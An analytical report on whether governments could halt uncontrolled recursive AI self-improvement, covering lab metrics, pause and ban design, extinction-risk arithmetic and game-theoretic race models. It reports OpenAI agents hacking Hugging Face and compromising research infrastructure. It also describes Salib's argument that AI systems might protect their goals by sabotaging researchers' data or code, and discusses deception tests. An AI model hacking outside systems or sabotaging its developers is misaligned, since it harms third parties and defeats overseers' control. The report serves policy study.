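# Would democratic governments and civil society stop uncontrolled recursive self-improvement in AI?

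## What recursive self-improvement is and what stopping it would require

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and train more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little human involvement. It becomes uncontrolled when its developers can no longer reliably direct, inspect or stop it. Neither Anthropic, which makes Claude, nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, claims to have achieved full recursive self-improvement, and both warn that it could put human control at risk. Both companies publish figures on how much of their research AI systems now do.

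Whether democratic governments would stop uncontrolled recursive self-improvement depends mostly on what voters want, what legislators will risk and what rival states are doing. It also depends on how the process works. Because the work can run from start to finish inside a company's own data centres, a law against releasing dangerous products would do little to stop it.

### The idea and its definitions

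In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for an extension of Good's argument.

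"Unquestionably" claims too much. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a machine able to do all the research might still face diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find, or might run short of chips or data. They therefore distinguish automating research from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if nobody adds more people or computing power from outside. A laboratory could automate its research without achieving self-sustaining acceleration.

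In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, under which an AI system must be able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The test is clear, but governments should hesitate to wait until a system meets it, because progress could become too fast to oversee while people are still involved in the work. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, raised a related objection to an Anthropic risk report earlier that year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

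### From assistance to a closed loop

AI research can be automated to different degrees. When AI assists, researchers decide what to do and hand parts of the work to it. When AI leads under supervision, a person gives a general instruction, the AI does most of the task, and the person checks it. In a closed loop, the AI finds the problem, plans the work, tests a solution and puts it to use without human involvement. The research group Epoch AI has a finer scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Leading under supervision corresponds to AL4.

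Anthropic rates its own research on that scale. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic rated none of the areas it measured at AL5.

OpenAI's account is harder to place on the scale. In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (an agent here is an AI system that works through a task by itself, running code as it goes). That ratio doesn't measure how much the agents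 accomplished, though. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to step in at least once, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI systems still lack judgement about what to work on, but they are already very good at pursuing a fixed goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, where two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week.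 However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models have become useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but they are still much worse than a good researcher who is working well.

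### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify the loop by multiplying three factors: how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, how much effective research effort grows when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product exceeds one, progress accelerates without further inputs.

The economists set the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the response of capabilities to better algorithms at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for many benchmarks. The remaining quantity, the effect of capabilities on research productivity, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra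 point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per index point. They took a survey in which Anthropic researchers put their output with a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about four times what it would be without AI, and spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. On these figures, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

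The evidence best supports the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but not with high confidence, because the estimates could be off in either direction. The 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more. They also list a newer estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. Replacing the tripling with that figure, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. On the other hand, if AI has only doubled researchers' output, the gain per point is about 4%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no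 study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

A more ordinary kind of acceleration has probably begun. After examining Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (covered by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

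### The laboratories measure themselves

Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic built its index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. OpenAI likewise used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and calls its measurements preliminary.

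METR's report is the closest thing to an outside check, but it has limits. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. He also notes that the report came just before a share sale in which Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position has a reason to make its progress look fast. None of this makes the figures wrong, but a minister who wanted to know whether AI was getting closer to improving itself without human help would currently have to ask its developers.

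### Development and deployment

Deployment is the release of a model to customers or the public. Development covers training runs, experiments and the use of unreleased models by a company's own staff. Self-improvement happens in development and can advance far before anyone outside the company sees a product. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A regulator could forbid the sale of Anthropic's next model without stopping any of these agents from working on its successor.

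Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that the effect of a restriction depends heavily on what it covers. After the company discovered that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, it paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for its latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued or resumed under tighter controls. On August 7, OpenAI confined its new Astra model to higher-security research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's interpretation is that researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

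A halt, meaning any binding measure that stops training or automated AI research, therefore has to cover the activity or the computing power. If it covers only one model, most of the work can continue with other models.

### What governments could do

The measures open to governments run from weak to strong roughly as follows.

| Measure | Who must act | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A legislature sets the duty; developers report to an agency | Stops nothing; covers accidents in training only if the law includes them |
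| Audit | A legislature compels access, or a developer grants it; outside evaluators inspect | Stops nothing; can examine internal research |
| Emergency shutdown order | An executive agency with legal power to give the order | A particular system: its public service, its training or its internal use, depending on the order |
| Pause | One developer, a group of developers, or a legislature | Training and internal research, if the terms name them, for a limited time |
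| Ban | A legislature | Whatever release or development the statute defines, permanently |
| Verified international agreement | Several states, with the developers in each | Training and internal research in every participating country |

Reporting and audits provide the information that all stronger measures rely on. Their value depends on what they cover. The agents that OpenAI caught in July had compromised its research infrastructure, so a duty to report only the failures of released products could have missed the episode. OpenAI itself favours a legal requirement that companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, as Ghaffary describes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The case for putting audits into law is that a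 company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

An emergency order works faster, but someone must already have the power to issue it and know which machines to turn off. It can also fail to cover the research. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Such an order controls who may use a model, but an order meant to stop self-improvement would have to explicitly bar the company from training the next one.

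A pause or ban has to define what it prohibits, a problem American legislators have had to face when drafting shutdown and ban bills. Anthropic's index shows how much the definition matters. By the company's own figures, a ban on fully autonomous AI research would have stopped none of its work in August 2026. Banning AI from leading the work even under supervision would have stopped about a quarter of it, and banning close collaboration with AI would have stopped more than nine-tenths. The most lenient ban is easy to pass now but may not restrict anything until the process is hard to stop, while the strictest would face opposition from the whole industry from the start.

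A single developer can pause immediately, but this has little effect because a rival takes the lead. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of slowing down, argues that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification is the hardest part because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever cheats may gain the lead. States have solved comparable problems before, as with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic says such arrangements took decades to build.

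Only governments can impose most of these measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's similar view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. Governments would need political will, meaning that those in power are ready to impose a halt and accept the losses. Political will differs from public approval because people can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, while a government that stops a training run may give up investment, tax revenue and perhaps a lead over a rival state.

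### Capability markers

Testing whether political will grows as AI improves requires knowing when AI improved. The longest series of measurements comes from METR, which tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. Mythos Preview then reached at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

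A second marker is the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote. It rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, though Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. The third is the share of research that Claude leads, which jumped between February and August 2026.

The length of the tasks AI systems can handle has lately doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold while a legislature spent a year passing a bill.

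## The argument that a weak response makes extinction likely

AI is improving much faster than legislatures pass laws, so governments may act too late or not at all. Some writers on AI risk see this as a reason to expect human extinction. The argument has three premises:

1. Recursive self-improvement will probably become possible in a form that its developers cannot control.
2. Governments, companies and the public will probably not stop it in time.
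3. If nobody stops it, it will probably kill everyone.

The conclusion is that extinction is likely. How likely depends on all three premises together, because the probabilities multiply:

risk = a(1 − s)d

Here *a* is the chance that uncontrolled self-improvement becomes possible, *s* is the chance that people then stop it in time, and *d* is the chance of extinction if they don't. The product is the chance of extinction by this route alone, so the total chance of extinction from AI is at least as high.

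### What the arithmetic implies

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The table sets *a* at 0.8 purely for illustration and varies the other two.

| Chance of extinction if nobody stops it (*d*) | Weak response (*s* = 0.1) | Even chance of a stop (*s* = 0.5) | Strong response (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 68.4% | 38% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 2% | 0.4% |

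A strong response cuts the risk by a factor of nine compared with a weak one in every row. But a weak response alone does not make the risk high. Someone who thinks uncontrolled self-improvement would probably be harmless gets a 3.6% chance of extinction even if governments do almost nothing. That is still alarming, but it is a tenth of the 36% in the row above.

A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so anyone who puts the risk above 90% must believe that the chance of stopping the process is below 10%. That is a confident claim about politics. A lower estimate of the risk requires much less pessimism about stopping the process. If *a* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.5, the risk is still 10% when people have a 75% chance of stopping it.

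### The case for expecting little

The best-known argument for a low *s* comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. In other versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

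Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look foolish, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving.

AI, in Yudkowsky's view, will produce smoke but never an alarm. Observers can explain away each impressive result, as many did when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and people concluded that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Experts are no better at seeing what is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky therefore expects experts to be still disagreeing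 in the last years or months before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. The essay's closing lines, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes, predict that people who wait for agreement will on average not act "until after it's essentially over". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

The essay was a reply to researchers who wanted to put off work on AI safety, so applying it to governments extends its argument. Its prediction has also held up only in part. Talking about self-improving AI no longer makes anyone look foolish, now that Anthropic and OpenAI both warn about it in public. However, the signs are still arguable. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, for instance, don't settle whether the research loop already sustains itself. One commenter on the essay added that people obey fire alarms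 partly because they have practised since childhood. The equivalent for AI might be for governments to agree beforehand on what would trigger a halt, so that nobody has to argue about ambiguous evidence at the time.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubts that even a visible disaster would be enough. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) argues that governments won't manage to restrict AI because they have already failed at an easier task. After a pandemic that killed millions, they did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Few people had a stake in that research, whereas enormous commercial interests favour AI.

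This reasoning works only if competence is a single trait that a government either has or lacks. Commenters objected that governments often handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly, and that COVID is just one example. A reply to another posting of Soares's essay noted that a scare might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down without any change in policy, which would also raise *s*.

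Yudkowsky and Soares made the full case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title implies that *d* is close to one. In the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* says that the hope of a large shock making the world act sensibly "seems to us like a fantasy". They think the reaction could be minimal or could backfire. But another page, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, says that a growing number of officials already do, and that the main obstacle is a lack of understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for a response, so they evidently don't think that *s* is fixed.

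### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, gave the most direct answer to this pessimism in November 2023. He argued that many stories about AI catastrophe rely on the unstated assumption that society will fail to notice the danger or barely react to it. He called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity.

One of his examples is a scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, a medical AI hacks a large cluster of chips, and the public forgets such news as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Barnett agreed with the philosopher Stefan Schubert's objection that people would be more frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year than by an oil spill, which is a familiar kind of accident and gives little reason to expect worse.

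Barnett thought that the events of 2023 supported this. President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Britain held a safety summit, Congress held a hearing, and leading scientists signed a statement that named extinction as a risk. All this happened when AI had barely affected the economy. The timing suggested to Barnett that advances in language models had caused the reaction, rather than lobbying by people worried about extinction.

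Barnett also explained why earlier writers had expected such a weak response from society. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had pictured a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then improve itself within weeks or hours. Society could hardly regulate an AI it didn't know about. By 2023, Barnett considered that scenario very unlikely because companies were releasing increasingly capable systems to millions of people.

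He therefore expected regulation to become stricter and broader as capabilities grew. He argued that people often think ahead, listen to experts and naturally care about not being killed by AI. Capabilities would also grow visibly over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate failures. When a sceptic doubted that governments would ever require tests able to catch a deceptive AI, Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Examples include testing a model in a realistic simulation, altering its internal weights and then questioning it, and using a second AI as a lie detector. He did not claim that such methods would be foolproof.

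Barnett was probably right that society would not ignore AI, but his evidence is weaker on whether it would stop AI. An audit, such as a required test for deception, would not stop development unless a failed test led to a halt. A law passed in 2034 would fulfil the forecast but come about six years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Governments can also loosen rules while capabilities grow, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

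His idea that visible danger produces regulation still has a large effect on the estimated risk. Suppose self-improvement is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 90% chance of extinction if nobody stops it, or fairly safe, with a 10% chance, and that people stop it half the time on average. If the danger is visible, they might stop the dangerous kind 80% of the time and the safe kind 20% of the time. With *a* at 0.8, the risk is then about 10%. If the danger is hidden and those rates are reversed, the risk is about 30%. Using only the averages would give 20% in both cases.

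Tests for deception matter more than their modest legal form suggests, because they help determine whether people notice the most dangerous systems.

### When people sleepwalk into disaster

Schubert (2016) made a general version of Barnett's argument years earlier, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He proposes that forecasters tend to underestimate how far people will go to avert a disaster they can see coming, which he calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. He suspects that forecasters make this mistake because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it.

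Readers pointed to disasters that people did sleepwalk into, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert replied that his claim was about forecasts: people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. That distinction is fair, but a few chosen examples can't establish the claim. As another commenter said, that would take a representative sample of old predictions, which Schubert doesn't have. He also accepts that people who study extinction risks may have already corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

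His list of the conditions that make sleepwalking more likely is more useful here. The catastrophe may come too fast for anyone to react. People may be unsure whether it will happen, or those who would have to act may find it hard to observe. Voters may see it coming but care more about immediate concerns. Conflict may hinder a response, or each party may leave the work to the others. The problem may also be technically harder than people first thought.

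Uncontrolled self-improvement could meet all five conditions. Progress is fast, and it happens inside private data centres whose owners produce most of the available figures. Voters are also worried about wars and prices. Rival states may each carry on for fear that the other will. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The fact that people fixed the year 2000 problem is only weak evidence that they would stop an AI race, because that problem had a known date and a known solution, and hardly anyone profited from leaving it alone.

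Schubert also separates warnings, which describe what will happen unless people act, from predictions, which take into account what people will do. Writers switch between the two, and a frightening prediction may prove false because it gets people to act. A reader who mistakes a warning for a prediction will overestimate the risk.

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes the risk he predicts from the risk under a weak response. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he puts the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. This prediction covers existential catastrophe from all sources, including irreversible collapse as well as extinction, and assumes that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risk. If they carried on as usual, Ord thinks the risk would be about twice as high,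 or 1 in 3.

Ord's estimate for unaligned AI alone is about 1 in 10. If a serious response halves that risk too, the risk under business as usual would be about 1 in 5. The response Ord has in mind includes safety research, which lowers *d*, as well as restrictions, which raise *s*, so his figures don't give the probability of a halt. They do show that someone can expect a fairly serious response and still put the risk from AI at 10%.

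### How much of the case rests on society

In April 2023, Schubert applied his distinction to Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which lists ten reasons for expecting catastrophe. Nine were about AI systems and only one was about how society would respond. Schubert thought the list worked well as a warning but not as a prediction. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, went further and called MIRI's argument almost more sociology than computer science. He reads it as assuming that people will react too late, won't give up benefits to reduce a risk and won't coordinate.

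MIRI's Rob Bensinger rejected this reading in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023), saying that he makes strong claims about how hard the technical problems are and only weak ones about people. One of the weak claims is that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AI, at least one would. Believing this takes very little pessimism about any single company. If each had an independent 5% chance of using it, the chance that at least one did would be about 92%.

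He also allows that governments might act. He is unsure whether people will panic and ban things, and he doubts that bans would be enough. A panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or by twenty with great luck, but somebody would still have to solve alignment before the delay ended. So a pause counts towards *s* only if it lasts until the danger has passed or people use the time to remove it.

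Schubert answered that whether AI causes extinction depends on the social response, which is uncertain, so extinction is uncertain too and its probability can't be very high. Bensinger accepted that there was a tension and called uncertainty about society one of the largest reasons he still had hope. But he thinks survival requires something so far beyond what civilisation has done before that one can doubt, without knowing the details, that it will happen.

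Schubert's argument is sound against claims that extinction is nearly certain, because a risk above 90% requires the chance of a stop to be below 10%. It is less effective against an estimate like 36%, because someone unsure whether *s* is 0.05 or 0.25 can still conclude that a stop is unlikely.

Bensinger's claim that the argument needs only weak assumptions about society is less convincing when the question is whether governments could halt self-improvement, because the answer depends on how much effort a halt would take, which is partly a political and industrial question. Yudkowsky's own estimates show this. In 2021 he judged that it would take an American effort on the scale of the Second World War to start buying significant time, and he said that the world would end before anyone came close. He later softened this view because the researcher Carl Shulman had pointed out that advanced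 chips depend on a single supply chain, which runs through one manufacturer of lithography machines. Controlling chips might then need only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, though that is still a huge demand.

### From "little has been done" to "little will be done"

People who expect a weak response often point to how little governments have done so far. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a society that will eventually act may do little while the danger seems remote.

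A worked example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose someone is 50% confident that society is responsive, meaning that it will act forcefully once the danger is plain. A responsive society would have done as little as ours has with probability 0.6, and an unresponsive one with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

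Confidence that society is responsive falls from 50% to about 39%. If a responsive society would stop the process 70% of the time and an unresponsive one 5% of the time, the probability that society stops it, *s*, falls from about 0.38 to 0.30. With *a* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.5, the estimated risk of extinction changes even less, rising from 25% to 28%.

Bensinger would dispute the 0.6. He argues that a civilisation that matched its efforts to the size of its problems would have started too early and left itself plenty of time, so we would already have seen it respond. Replacing 0.6 with 0.1 cuts the confidence to about 10%. But his argument counts against a far-sighted society, and the response could also come from a short-sighted one that ignores a danger until it is obvious and then reacts strongly. Such a society would have looked just as passive until now.

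Soares's harder question for the optimists is why the voices of reason should be louder in 2041 than they were in 2021. Barnett would answer that AI itself will have changed and that people will be reacting to something they can see. That answer becomes easier to check every year. Suppose several obvious failures occur and governments still do little, which would have a probability of only 0.3 in a responsive society. The same calculation then lowers the 39% to 17%. Inaction after such failures would be strong evidence about whether democracies would act, unlike inaction in 2017, which was almost no evidence.

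### Whether AI systems would choose to improve themselves

Governments would have less to stop if AI systems avoided self-improvement on their own. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many would, which would lower *a*. He disputes the usual view that a capable system will improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. He argues that a more capable successor endangers the system that builds it, just as it endangers people, because it may have different goals and will be better at achieving them. When he writes that an AI would "fear" this danger, he means only that a goal-seeking system would act as if it did.

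Copying the original's goals into the successor would not reliably solve the problem, because a system can learn something other than what its trainers reward. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they put it in a version with twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest. A system that trains its own successor would face the same difficulty.

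Whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself and aligning a successor. Salib thinks they will most likely arrive in that order, because almost anyone can understand the risk, only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress would then level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", and people would have a chance to solve alignment first. He adds that AI systems might coordinate on holding back more easily than people do, for example by showing one another their code.

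Salib gives no probability. If his argument lowered *a* from 0.8 to 0.4 and *d* stayed at 0.5, the risk under a weak response would fall from 36% to 18%.

The right discount is probably smaller. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, and he excludes from his argument AI research tools that have no model of their own goals. Much of today's automation is closer to these cases than to a system deciding alone to rebuild itself. Even where Claude leads Anthropic's research, staff give the instructions and check the results. A company that wants faster progress can also train its systems to do such work without resisting.

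The outcome Salib describes would not be entirely safe either. A system that protects its goals by not building a successor may have goals its developers never intended. He suggests that such systems might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code to stop them from building something more capable. This sabotage could delay superintelligence, but it would also mean that developers had already lost some control over their systems.

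### Strong responses that fail

A government can also react forcefully and still fail. Barnett himself worries more about hasty rules than about indifference. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It made breaking digital locks illegal even when nobody infringed a copyright, and some critics argue that it discouraged cryptography research while doing little to reduce piracy.

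A halt on AI research could fail in the same way. A government could present a ban on fully autonomous research, or on work with a single model, as decisive action while most of the research continues.

The formula can account for this if *s* is the chance that governments act forcefully multiplied by the chance that their action works. Suppose they are 90% likely to act, but their action has only a 20% chance of being well designed, early enough and lasting. Then *s* is 0.18, and with *a* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.5 the risk is about 33%, barely better than the 36% under a weak response. If better preparation raised the 20% to 60%, the risk would fall to about 18% without any increase in political will.

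Timing is part of that second factor. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a visible AI failure could prompt an effective response only if, among other conditions, it happens while prevention is still possible. According to *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, almost nobody is working out what to do if a warning comes. The essay says that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warning, but it describes that assumption as weaker now. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have little faith that a shock would prompt an effective response, also want the response to begin before one happens. A government that waited for an accident before defining "automated AI research" would have to draft its law while the research continued.

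## Models of when states would choose to stop

Even if a government knows how to write a halt, whether it wants one depends partly on what it expects rival governments to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, can model this decision. A game lists the players, their options and the payoff each player gets from every combination of options. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

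### A worked example

Suppose two states can each race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, or halt. The payoffs here are invented. If both halt, life goes on much as before and each gets 50. If either or both race, a catastrophe follows with probability *p* and both get 0. If there is no catastrophe, a state that raced alone gets 100 and its rival gets 20, while two states that both raced have an even chance of winning and get 60 each on average.

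| Outcome | Payoff | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 50 each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 60(1 − *p*) each | 54 | 42 | 24 |
| One races: the racer | 100(1 − *p*) | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| One races: the state that halted | 20(1 − *p*) | 18 | 14 | 8 |

Each state gets 60(1 − *p*) if both race and 50 if both halt. At *p* = 0.1, racing together gives each state 54, so neither wants a joint halt. Both do better with a joint halt once *p* exceeds 1/6.

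The halt is not yet stable at *p* = 0.3, though, because a state gets 50 by keeping to it and 70 by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The halt needs enforcement until *p* reaches 1/2, when a state that breaks it gets 100(1 − *p*) = 50, the same as it gets by keeping to it.

When *p* is above 1/2, the game becomes a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which neither state gains by breaking a joint halt. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every *p* below 1, because a state whose rival races gets 60(1 − *p*) by racing and only 20(1 − *p*) by halting. So two governments that fully accept the danger can still race because each expects the other to.

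How much trust states need depends on *p*. At *p* = 0.6, a state should halt only if it is at least 62% confident that its rival will too. At *p* = 0.8, 21% confidence is enough.

When *p* is between 1/6 and 1/2, the threat of a renewed race can deter cheating, provided that cheating is detected early. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheat, the other state resumes racing on equal terms, so the cheat gets 60(1 − *p*) instead of 100(1 − *p*). Cheating is then worse than complying if the chance of detection exceeds about 71% at *p* = 0.3, or about 42% at *p* = 0.4, so inspections can be less reliable when both states think the race is more dangerous.

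### When governments come to fear the race

States act on their estimates of *p*, whatever its true value. If both governments put *p* at 0.1, neither sees a reason to stop. If their estimates rise to 0.3, both want a treaty, but each would be tempted to break it. At 0.6, neither would be tempted to break it, but each would still fear being the only one to stop.

Both governments have to become worried enough to halt. If one believes that *p* is 0.6 and the other 0.3, the less worried state would break the halt. The more worried state, knowing this, would race too, because it estimates that racing is worth 24 and halting alone only 8.

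The threshold of 1/2 also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. In the example, winning alone is 50 points better than a joint halt, and catastrophe is 50 points worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, finds that in a similar game, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint halt holds from *p* = 10%. Scoring catastrophe at −400 in our example gives the same result. A government that takes extinction seriously might think the ratio should be higher, but one commenter pointed out that a leader may see superintelligence as a personal escape from ageing and death, which would make winning enormously valuable to them.

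More capable AI can increase the rewards of racing as well as the danger. If the payoff for racing alone rose from 100 to 150, with the payoff for catastrophe back at 0, a halt would hold only if *p* were at least 2/3. So advances in AI don't automatically make governments more willing to stop, even if they make everyone more afraid.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence can't be a model for AI. In his view, a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, so a state that had halted would have nothing to retaliate with. The post replies that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is. This is also true of the worked example, where the loser's 20 doesn't appear in the condition 50 ≥ 100(1 − *p*). However, how bad losing is does affect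 how confident a state must be that its rival will halt. If losing were worth 0 instead of 20, two racers would get only 50(1 − *p*) each on average, and the confidence needed at *p* = 0.6 would rise from 62% to 67%.

### From cutting corners to stopping

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams can't choose to stop. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team that chooses a lower safety level is therefore more likely to win, but if it wins, a disaster for everyone is also more likely.

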